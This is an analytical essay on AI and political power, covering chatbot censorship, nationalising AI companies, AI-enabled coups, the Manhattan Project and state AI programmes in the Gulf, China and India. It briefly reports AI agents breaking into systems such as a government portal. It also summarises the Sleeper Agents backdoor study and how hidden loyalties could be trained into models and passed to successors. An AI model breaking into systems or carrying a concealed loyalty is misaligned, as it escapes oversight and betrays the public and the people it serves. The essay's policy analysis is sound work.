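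Another experiment in the same study covers requests from citizens. It varies several features of a request separately to distinguish a reaction to political organising from a reaction to the request's ideology or to domestic politics. The distinction matters for a regime's survival because a chatbot that criticises a minister but won't help neighbours plan a march would protect the government where it is most vulnerable.

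These experiments measure models' answers but not their effect on what people believe or do, so they cannot show that chatbot censorship keeps a government in power. The censorship may even worsen the ruler's information problem if officials rely on the same models as the public. A government could keep an uncensored model for itself, but much of the model's information about the country would still come from people who censor themselves.

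### Would AI agents be loyal?

The legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that states cannot control autonomous AI in the way they control people, because laws work partly through the threat of punishment and autonomous AI does not fear it. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable to this loss of control as democracies.

The argument overlooks training as a means of control. If engineers could reliably train drones to obey, a ruler would not need to control them through fear. Engineers cannot do this yet, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 showed. A ruler who relied on similar agents for protection would take a serious risk, even if the agents had no political aims.

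Unreliable machines would not replace the check that human enforcers provide. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order the more monstrous it is, but a faulty AI agent might fail on a harmless order and still carry out a massacre, or kill people whom nobody had ordered it to kill. Developers can train models to refuse abusive orders, but a government that has the model weights can try to remove those refusals with further training.

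### Keeping power and seizing it

The claim that AI helps existing autocracies last is different from the claim that it helps elected leaders become autocrats. *AI-tocracy* supports the first claim for one country, one technology and one threat to the regime, public unrest. It did not study coups by insiders, which automation might make easier. AI probably helps autocrats contain public unrest, but nobody yet knows how much longer it keeps them in power.

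The second claim has less evidence behind it, but the effect it describes could be larger. An elected leader who wants to stay in office after losing a vote needs soldiers, police and officials to break the law, and many would refuse. Obedient machines could replace them. The machines would add less to the power of an established autocrat, who has usually removed such people already. But the elected leader would first have to acquire the machines, perhaps through a central AI project, and a legislature or court could still intervene.

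Sania and colleagues found surveillance tools and weak safeguards in democracies, but none of their six cases involves an elected leader who used AI to end democracy. Democracies can also decline for reasons other than AI, as the United States did in 2025 according to V-Dem.

The two claims call for different policies. Keeping advanced chips from China might limit what the Chinese police can do with AI, but it would not stop an American president from misusing AI at home. Preventing such misuse would require laws on who may command automated police and soldiers, and on which decisions must stay with people who can lawfully refuse.

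## Could a state-run AI project stay accountable in a democracy?

A state-run AI project could stay accountable in a democracy, but probably only if Congress established legal checks on it before it began and at least one independent developer kept its models nearly as capable. In a single secret project, the people who already command the army would also control the most capable AI. Leaving AI to private companies keeps those powers separate, but it lets a few executives make decisions for everyone that voters cannot reverse.

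### From public shares to a secret project

Americans use "nationalisation" for very different arrangements. The mildest is a public fund that holds a few non-voting shares. A golden share goes further by letting a government veto particular decisions. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel and separately converted grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company.

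In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined that the US government would bring AI laboratories and cloud companies into a consortium for national security reasons. Joining would be voluntary, according to *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. In the most extreme version, a government gathers the best researchers and chips into one secret project, as the United States did for the atomic bomb.

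| Arrangement | Who decides what to build and release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Small passive stake | The company's executives | Courts and regulators, as with any company |
| Golden share | Executives, unless an official uses the veto | Courts, if the official exceeds the share's terms |
| Half the voting shares | Executives and the public shareholder, since either can block the other | Congress, by changing the law; courts |
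| Voluntary consortium | Officials set goals and security rules, and companies do the work | Congress, through the budget; companies, by leaving |
| Allied partnership | Member governments and companies, by agreed voting rules | Each member's parliament, if it can withhold money or chips |
| Full public ownership | A ministry or public board | Congress, courts and voters, if the work is public |
| Single secret project | The president and a few officials | Only the legislators and judges whom officials inform |

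### The case for public control

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a handful of rich men control a weapon of mass destruction. He cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a limit on when regulators may block a model does not exempt its maker from lawsuits. He makes a better point about secrecy, which is that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether warnings about AI are sincere or meant to help sell shares. One Anthropic researcher, for example, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

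In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman says the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies, and that their owners should get nothing. He was replying to the many readers who thought he wanted a bailout. However, the act does not transfer ownership, and Congress let its power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Harry Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Ackerman worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security agencies, but a seizure under this act would give control of it to the president, who runs those agencies.

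Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June 2026, is more workable. It would take half the equity of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue, as a one-time tax paid in shares. The idea comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026). They left the tax rate to politicians, but wanted it high enough to give the public an adequate voice in corporate decisions.

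In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and be able to block harmful decisions. Under his proposal, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would go to a labour representative, and others to people with expertise in AI safety, privacy, public safety and managing large funds.

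However, directors and executives, rather than shareholders, usually decide whether to release a model, so the commission's power would depend mainly on seats on company boards. Sanders promised equal representation on boards in that article, but the bill's summary mentions only voting shares. With exactly half the seats, the commission could stop a release but couldn't force the company to do anything else.

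The dividend could also weaken the commission over time. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year to cover the payout. After ten years its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent, and private shareholders could outvote it.

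The same seven commissioners would hold half of every large American AI developer. They could make all the developers slow down together, whereas no company can easily slow down alone. A president who controlled the commission could also make all the developers help him. The bill's summary lists ethics rules for commissioners but no protection against dismissal. Such protection might not be enough. In 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for cause.

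The timetable is also unrealistic. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI from their other businesses, whereas the telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

In June, Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it. Trump has spoken warmly of a public stake, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, but both seem to want something much smaller. Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that people with such plans hoped to "buy off the public" with 5 per cent.

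Supporters of public control disagree about when it makes sense. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders shared the senator's fear of concentrated power but rejected his proposed fund. Two months later, their *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argued for taking over the two companies if investors abandoned them. The price would be low then, but the public would inherit companies that might not be able to pay for their chips.

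Some socialists object to public ownership of AI altogether. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour and would remain one under public ownership. This is a useful warning about the dividend, because a commission whose fund earns more when AI replaces workers has a reason to tolerate their replacement, even if one of its seven members represents workers.

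### The case against it

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every version of public ownership. He expects officials to choose which companies succeed, and companies to focus on pleasing officials instead of customers. He argues that the United States would then lose the competition and private investment that gave it a lead. He also argues that a government with a stake in AI companies could influence what their models tell people.

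Thierer's best evidence on cronyism is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn ran the board in the late 1970s and found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. But those airlines were private companies, so the case shows that regulators can end up serving the companies they regulate. That could happen to an AI regulator whether or not the government owned shares in AI companies.

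The U.S. Steel case is a closer comparison. Thierer reports that the administration has already used its special stake, known as a golden share, to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. If the government can use a golden share to save a steel plant before an election, it could also use one to change how a chatbot answers questions about the president. However, the Pentagon banned Anthropic without owning shares in it, and officials can threaten broadcasters through their licences. Refusing public ownership would therefore remove only one of the government's means of pressure.

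Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. A tax could share the profits just as well as a public fund does, with less risk of political interference. Regulation could replace public votes if it were strict enough. If officials still could not stop a dangerous release, his approach would leave that decision to the executives whom Ackerman and Sanders distrust.

Kalash's compromise is a separate fund with few or no votes, meant to keep the state from going easy on companies it partly owns. Any board seats would go to independent people with a purely financial mandate. If a company failed, the state would not rescue it automatically, and safety documents held by a third party would remain available. The shares would give ministers no way to censor a model and the public no way to stop one. Adding a separate regulator that can block releases would achieve most of what Sanders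 wants without making one body both owner and regulator.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how advanced AI could help a few people take over a country, including an established democracy. It identifies three dangers, which apply to companies as well as governments.

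The most obvious danger is AI that is loyal to one leader. It would free a president, as it would an autocrat, from depending on people who might refuse an illegal order. A state project could produce such AI without anyone intending to. Generals want systems that obey the chain of command, which the president heads, so engineers might leave out any check on whether an order is legal.

Company executives could stop depending on their employees in the same way. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The staff had power because the company could not run without them. An executive with a workforce of obedient AI researchers could ignore such a threat. But the executive would still have no soldiers, so personal loyalty is more dangerous in a state project.

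Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. An AI system could pass every test and still serve whoever had tampered with its training, whether a president, an executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy. If that system then helped build the next one, it could train the same loyalty into it.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that hiding a political loyalty in an AI model is technically plausible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Their models had simple triggers, not political loyalties, and the researchers had planted the triggers on purpose.

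The risk of hidden loyalties in an AI system depends more on how secret the project is than on who owns it. Companies and classified projects can both refuse outside auditors, but a classified project can also make it a crime for insiders to describe what they have seen. A public project that opened its training records to several independent teams would be safer than a private laboratory that answered only to its own board.

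The remaining danger is that a few people might have much better AI than anyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run many copies of it at once and do in weeks what would take their opponents years. Company executives have some of this advantage today, before their strongest models are released. Competition limits it, because rival laboratories can usually catch up soon. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, and secrecy would keep Congress from knowing how far ahead it was.

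A president also has more ways to use such an advantage than a company executive does. Davidson and colleagues describe taking over the military, building a private force through automated industry, and gradually dismantling the checks on an elected office. An executive would probably have to sell AI to the army first or spend years building factories, while a president could start weakening the checks immediately. But no current AI could run a coup, and this argument depends on developers learning to make much more capable systems obey.

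### One project or several?

According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not think this very likely. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares a single Western project with several. A single project would end the race between American laboratories and give thieves fewer targets, but it would concentrate power and might innovate less.

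A single American project might widen the country's lead over China by pooling chips, which would leave more time for caution, or it might frighten China into speeding up. Bureaucracy might also slow the project down. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall question very unclear, but lean against a single project because of concerns about power concentration.

Choosing how many AI projects to have is difficult because having more of them can lower the risk of a takeover but raise the risk of theft. Suppose plotters have a 5 per cent chance of capturing each project. If there were three equally strong projects instead of one, and the plotters needed at least two of them, the risk of a takeover would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But if spies have a 10 per cent chance of stealing the model from each project, the chance that they steal at least one would rise from 10 per cent with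 one project to 27 per cent with three.

Having several projects therefore lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of theft and of an accident at the most careless laboratory. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is based on the projects failing independently. Sanders's commission would make their failures less independent, since one small group would influence all the projects. A shared cloud supplier or a common starting model would have the same effect.

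Security is the strongest reason to centralise, but governments can improve it without merging the laboratories. They could require every laboratory to protect its model weights to the same standard and help companies defend themselves against foreign spies. Several well-guarded projects under one strict law look better than a single project, unless a race between them makes the law impossible to enforce.

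### What the atomic bomb project shows

The Manhattan Project was a single secret project in a democracy. The US Army took charge in 1942, and the project eventually employed more than 100,000 people. It cost about $2 billion, which Congress provided without knowing what the project was.

| Date | What members of Congress learned |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Nothing officially. The money came from the president's emergency funds and vaguely labelled Army budgets |
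| June 1943 | Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into military waste, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. War Secretary Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did |
| February 1944 | Stimson and his colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives, who agreed to help hide the budget |
| June 1944 | They told four senators |
| May 1945 | Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
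| 6 August 1945 | The other members learned with the public, when the White House announced that the bomb had struck Hiroshima |

About a dozen of the 531 members of Congress had therefore received an official account before Hiroshima. Truman did not get a full briefing until 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. There were good reasons for wartime secrecy, but the Soviet Union still knew more about the bomb's design than Congress did, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs was spying for it at Los Alamos.

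After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in atomic energy. Many scientists campaigned against it, and Senator Brien McMahon proposed civilian control instead. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, each subject to Senate confirmation. The commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

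The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", so members no longer depended on a war secretary to decide whom to tell. The committee could draft laws, which most joint committees cannot do. Civilians held the finished bombs at first, though presidents began moving them to the armed forces in the 1950s.

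Civilian control gave the public little say. The act made most information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it existed and allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. In April 1947, a commission official ordered staff to keep documents on human radiation experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans learned the extent of those experiments only in the 1990s.

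Legislators with security clearances did not necessarily restrain the programme either. In late 1949, three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, as did their scientific advisers. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, pressed hard for it, and Truman ordered the work in January 1950. The committee used much of its influence to promote atomic energy. The commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split those jobs in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

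The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb fails in several ways. AI already belongs to companies with millions of customers, so the US government could not start a project in complete secrecy, and taking over those companies would lead to lawsuits and resignations from the start. Outsiders can use AI and judge it, which nobody could do with the bomb. But the theft of an AI model is easier to hide, because a copy fits on a few storage drives, while making bomb material requires enormous plants.

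AI is also more dangerous than the atomic bomb to the government that owns it. AI could be used to arrest legislators, censor newspapers or run a ministry, which an atomic bomb could not. The Manhattan Project needed huge numbers of workers, any of whom might have leaked information. An AI project that automated its own research could need far fewer, and they could all be people the president trusted. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came a year after Hiroshima, but a law passed after a president had gained such an AI system might come too late to limit its use.

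### Which safeguards would work?

The clearest lesson from 1974 is to split authority. One body should build AI, another should decide whether it is safe, and neither should command the forces that use it. A single project could be limited to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, while competing companies adapted the result for customers. This would give the project fewer ways to profit from its position, but it would still have the raw model before anyone else. A separate agency should therefore control the chips and require several people to approve their use.

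Oversight requires cleared legislators, but they need more than briefings. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. An AI committee would need its own engineers, direct access to the models and the power to suspend funding. To avoid the Joint Committee's fate, Congress could rotate the committee's members and reserve seats for people from other committees, who have less reason to protect the project.

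Whistleblowers can help only if the people they accuse cannot block their complaints. In 2019 an intelligence officer told an inspector general that Trump had tried to pressure Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Staff on a secret AI project should be able to take complaints directly to the cleared committee and to a judge. But this safeguard weakens as AI replaces the staff.

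The most direct way to address the problem of AI systems being personally loyal to a leader is to make them refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in rules for this and test that models follow them, even when the orders come from the head of state. The rules would work best in obvious cases, such as an order to arrest opposition legislators. Lawyers disagree about whether many surveillance and military orders are legal, and a system that refused every disputed order would be useless in an emergency. An AI system could instead pass those orders to a human who is legally free to refuse them.

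A government could train away a military model's refusals, so retraining should require approval from more than one branch of government, and independent testers should check the model afterwards. American law currently discourages suppliers from building in such refusals. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that trains its model to refuse tasks may be "manipulating" it. Congress could fix that by requiring all military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders.

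The last option is to share ownership with other democracies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. He thinks it could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than a project run by one state or by the largest technology companies. An American president would find it harder to misuse the project if foreign partners could see the misuse and stop it.

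Allies could help keep a state-run AI project accountable only if they had real power over it. Britain worked on the atomic bomb with the United States during the war, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off from cooperation. Allies in an AI partnership would need to keep some of the chips on their own soil, and the United States should not be able to run the strongest model without those allies. The satellite organisation Intelsat, which Forethought has discussed as a model for a US-led coalition, eventually capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent, which kept the United States from deciding alone.

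Belfield would start with a pilot project and increase investment as it succeeded. That is sensible, because governments could leave if the partnership became too secretive. But he would later merge the remaining projects into the partnership, which would remove the independent laboratories that could expose or resist it if it were captured. It would be safer to stop before that merger and hold the outside laboratories to the same security rules.

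## Do state-backed AI programmes outside the United States spread power?

State-backed programmes have put advanced AI chips in more countries, but most of those countries still need American permission to buy more. China is the main exception, because it makes its own AI chips and its laboratories are less than a year behind the American ones. Elsewhere, public money has mostly paid for data centres to run foreign models and for weaker domestic models. Who gains power inside each country depends on who controls the programme, and in the Gulf that is often a member of the ruling family.

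### What governments are paying for

China funds the supply of AI and promotes demand for it. The third phase of its national chip fund, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025. To increase demand, China's cabinet issued the AI+ plan in August 2025, which set targets for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A laboratory may gain more from customers whom officials have told to adopt AI than from a grant.

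In the United Arab Emirates, the technology company G42 builds data centres and models, and the state-backed investment firm MGX buys stakes in AI companies and infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, which plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026). That sum would pay for about 1 per cent of the planned capacity, at the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a similar site in Abu Dhabi.

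India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The mission subsidises chip rental for researchers and companies, including Sarvam AI, which trains models for Indian languages. Kalash cites reports that the government could take a small stake in Sarvam in return. He thinks the size of the stake matters less than the principle that the state may ask for a share of a company's value if public compute helps to create it.

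The EU and its member states have chosen 19 AI factories, where researchers and small companies can get help training models. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Switzerland spent far less on Apertus, a model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and its training code and data sources were published along with the weights.

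Announced totals are a poor guide to spending, so the table sets them beside what each programme has delivered.

| Programme | Money announced | Spent or delivered | Owner | Main chips | Models | Who can audit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chip and AI funds | 404 billion yuan | Stakes in chipmakers and AI start-ups | Finance ministry, state banks and state companies | Huawei and other Chinese makers; Nvidia where available | None of their own; Chinese laboratories release many | State auditors and Party inspectors |
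| Stargate UAE | More than $30 billion | Two 100-megawatt buildings, due to open by the end of 2026 | G42 | Nvidia | OpenAI's; the UAE also has Jais and K2 Think | Its owners; US export officials, for the chips |
| Humain | $2.5 billion sought at first | Data centres under construction | Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Nvidia and AMD | ALLaM, an Arabic model | Its owners; US export officials, for the chips |
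| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees | About 1.7 billion rupees in 2024–25; some 38,000 chips for rent | The government runs it; private companies own most of the chips | Nvidia | Sarvam's | Parliament and the national auditor |
| EU factories and gigafactories | €20 billion for gigafactories | 19 factories chosen; no gigafactory running | The EU and member states, with companies in the gigafactories | Nvidia and AMD | Those of the researchers and companies they host | European Parliament and Court of Auditors |
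| Apertus | About 20 million francs, plus supercomputer time | Two finished models | Public universities | Nvidia | Apertus | Public auditors; anyone can inspect the model |

The sums are not comparable, because China's chip fund will invest over many years in factories that also make chips for cars and phones, while the figure for Stargate UAE is the cost of one site. The audits in the last column also serve very different purposes. In 2022 the Party's inspectors put the head of China's chip fund, Ding Wenwu, under investigation for corruption. That was a serious check on him, but it protected the Party's money and gave the public no say in how the fund invests.

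### From money to power in Abu Dhabi

Public money becomes power in steps. A government pays for a data centre, fills it with chips, runs a model on them and gets ministries and companies to rely on the model. Most of the power comes from the last step, because anyone who can withdraw a service that others need can ask for something in return for continuing to provide it.

Stargate UAE is the first stage of a campus planned for 5 GW. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and the US software company Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, put the cost above $30 billion, about 50 per cent more than forecast the previous spring. Epoch AI's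 *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion for the first gigawatt alone, including chips.

The UAE also made foreign policy concessions in return for access to American chips. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that the country agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Cutting those ties meant giving up the only other supplier it could have threatened to use.

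The first 200 megawatts (MW) will need about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to an analyst's estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power will equal that of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. It thinks G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. In August, the company building the site said both 100 MW buildings were enclosed and on schedule, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In mid-November, Epoch AI still listed no capacity in operation and expected the site to open in December. But its latest satellite image was a year old, so its forecast is partly an educated guess.

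G42 depends on a US regulation of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), to keep buying chips. The regulation lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status. The National Law Review warns that press reports overstated the change, because American officials must approve each recipient by name and the underlying controls remain in place.

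G42's own approval lasts 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, so it would expire around 10 April 2027 if the period began when the rule was published. After that, G42 must either become a "U.S. company" or apply for a new approval. The Commerce Department would decide on the application within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, are already on the approved list.

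The models that run on these chips will mostly be OpenAI's, and Emirati institutions are already arranging to rely on them. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 on 2 November 2026. ADNOC will use OpenAI's software to coordinate drilling plans, transport and sales, and expects plans that used to take months to take hours. Staff will still make the important decisions, but after a few years ADNOC may no longer have enough people who can make such plans without the software.

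| Step | What the UAE and G42 can stop | What American suppliers can stop | What the US government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Construction, and Emirati investment in American data centres | The rent that makes the site pay, if OpenAI leaves | Emirati purchases of American companies, on security grounds |
| Chips | The machines already on the site, by seizing or unplugging them | Nvidia's deliveries, repairs and software updates | New deliveries, by withdrawing approval |
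| Model | The use of OpenAI's models in Emirati ministries | OpenAI's models and their updates | OpenAI's service, through sanctions or a new export rule |
| Users | Any local user's access, including by cutting power or connections | Individual accounts | Large-scale use by Chinese companies |

These switches take effect at very different speeds. If OpenAI withdrew its models, ADNOC would lose the service the same day. If Washington stopped new chip deliveries, the installed ones would keep working for years, and G42 would fall behind only gradually. The UAE's strongest move would be to seize the site. That would give it the chips and possibly copies of the models on them, which is the danger Amodei has warned about. But it would lose updates and every later generation of chips, so it could probably make this move only once.

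The UAE does have models to fall back on. Cabral names two built there, Jais and K2 Think, and ADNOC has its own 70-billion-parameter model for energy work. G42 could run any of these, or any open-weight model from abroad, on the chips it owns. This fallback is less national than it looks, though. The Emirati university behind K2 Think built the first version on Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba, and only later moved to its own base model.

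Iran can also disrupt data centres in the Gulf. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE now expects to spread the project's later stages over several sites, with air defences and some facilities underground. These measures would make the computers harder to destroy, but would not reduce the power that Nvidia, OpenAI and the US Commerce Department have over the project.

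### Do more programmes mean less concentration?

State-backed AI programmes outside the United States do spread power, by a simple count of owners. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each owner's share, here of AI chips, and adding the results. The total is the chance that two chips picked at random have the same owner, so a total of 1 means one owner has all the chips.

Suppose American owners hold 75 per cent of the world's AI chips, Chinese owners 15 per cent, and ten other countries 1 per cent each. The index is 0.75² + 0.15² + 10 × 0.01², or 0.586. Now suppose the ten countries start national programmes and double their shares to 2 per cent each, while the American share falls to 65 per cent. The index drops to 0.449, and this is a real dispersal of ownership.

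The result changes if control is measured by who can stop the supply of new chips. If all ten countries buy American chips under American export law, the US government has a veto over 85 per cent of the market both before and after the programmes, so the index stays at 0.745. These shares are invented, and a veto over future chips is weaker than ownership because the ten countries keep the chips they have already installed. The true effect therefore lies between the two calculations, closer to the first in the short run and to the second over a decade.

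Scale also limits how far these programmes spread power. One European gigafactory would have about as many chips as the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. India's 38,000 subsidised chips are spread over many users, and the Swiss team trained Apertus on about 4,000. These amounts are enough to train a useful model, but not one that competes with the best American models. These programmes, apart from China's, have therefore increased the number of countries that can run and adapt AI much more than the number that could build the most powerful systems.

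That smaller gain still matters. Turbov argues that a country relying entirely on one power's AI for critical infrastructure gives that power leverage over its strategic choices. A state that can run even a mediocre model for its hospitals and tax offices is harder to threaten. Its engineers also learn to test foreign models, a skill Australia's government lacked when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

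New programmes can also make other countries dependent on them. Al Olama expects a few models to dominate the world, and says the UAE exports models to countries that cannot build them. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). A ministry in a poorer country that bought these services would depend on Abu Dhabi, which itself depends on Washington. The ministry would gain another possible supplier, but either government could cut it off.

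### Do they deepen dependence on a few suppliers?

Nvidia appears in every row of the table of programmes, although China buys from it only where it can. Governments that want independence from American technology are paying a large part of their budgets to an American chip company. In that sense the claim is correct. But the fair comparison is with what these countries would do otherwise, which is usually to rent everything from abroad. How long a country could carry on after a foreign supplier cut it off depends on what it owns:

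- A ministry that uses a foreign chatbot can lose it within minutes.
- A country that rents foreign servers but runs its own software has as long as the contract or the supplier's patience lasts.
- A country that owns its chips has several years, until they wear out or become too slow.
- A country that also has a model's weights can keep using that model for as long as it has any suitable chips.

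National programmes therefore replace dependence on foreign AI services, which could be cut off in a day, with dependence on foreign chips, where a cutoff would take years to do harm. That is an improvement, and countries can get much of it cheaply by downloading an open-weight model such as Apertus. But as more ministries come to rely on AI, each country will have more to lose if it cannot replace its chips when they wear out.

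Recent American rules show how the suppliers' government can use this position. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to chips that closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies train models in foreign data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* explains that exporters will need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give companies based in China, Russia and about 20 other places more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. That threshold is about 0.3 per cent of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Data centres must check who owns or controls their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence.

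The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely places for smuggling. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if those companies meet reporting requirements. A public AI programme in Malaysia would therefore need American permission for its own chips, while an American cloud company could build a data centre nearby without it. The rule is meant to stop China from getting chips, but it also gives these countries a reason to rent from American companies instead of owning chips themselves.

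The United States also influences these countries' domestic policies. The department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Disclosure may be good policy for Malaysia anyway, but its government is plainly making such choices with American policy in mind.

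The United States also depends on other countries. Nvidia relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its best chips, and TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them. The Netherlands therefore has more leverage over frontier AI than most countries with a national programme, although using it against the United States would do the Netherlands serious harm. The Gulf states have capital that American developers want. These are reasons to doubt that the US government would cut off an ally lightly, but they don't help India or Brazil much.

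### Who gains power inside the country?

A programme can spread power among states while concentrating it within one of them. Through Stargate, the UAE has gained standing and capacity that larger and richer democracies lack. Inside the country, the gain goes largely to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42 and is also the national security adviser and the president's brother. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If that happens, the rest of the government will work on machines owned by a company that the country's security chief controls.

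No elected body can investigate how he uses that position. The UAE's Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a limited electorate, can advise on laws but not block them. American export officials are the outsiders best placed to examine G42, since they can make its approval depend on good records. But they are mainly concerned with whether chips reach China. According to Mondaq, they judge each applicant on American national security and foreign policy interests and on how well it complies with the rules. They could treat surveillance of Emiratis as a foreign policy matter, but Mondaq describes no obligation to do so.

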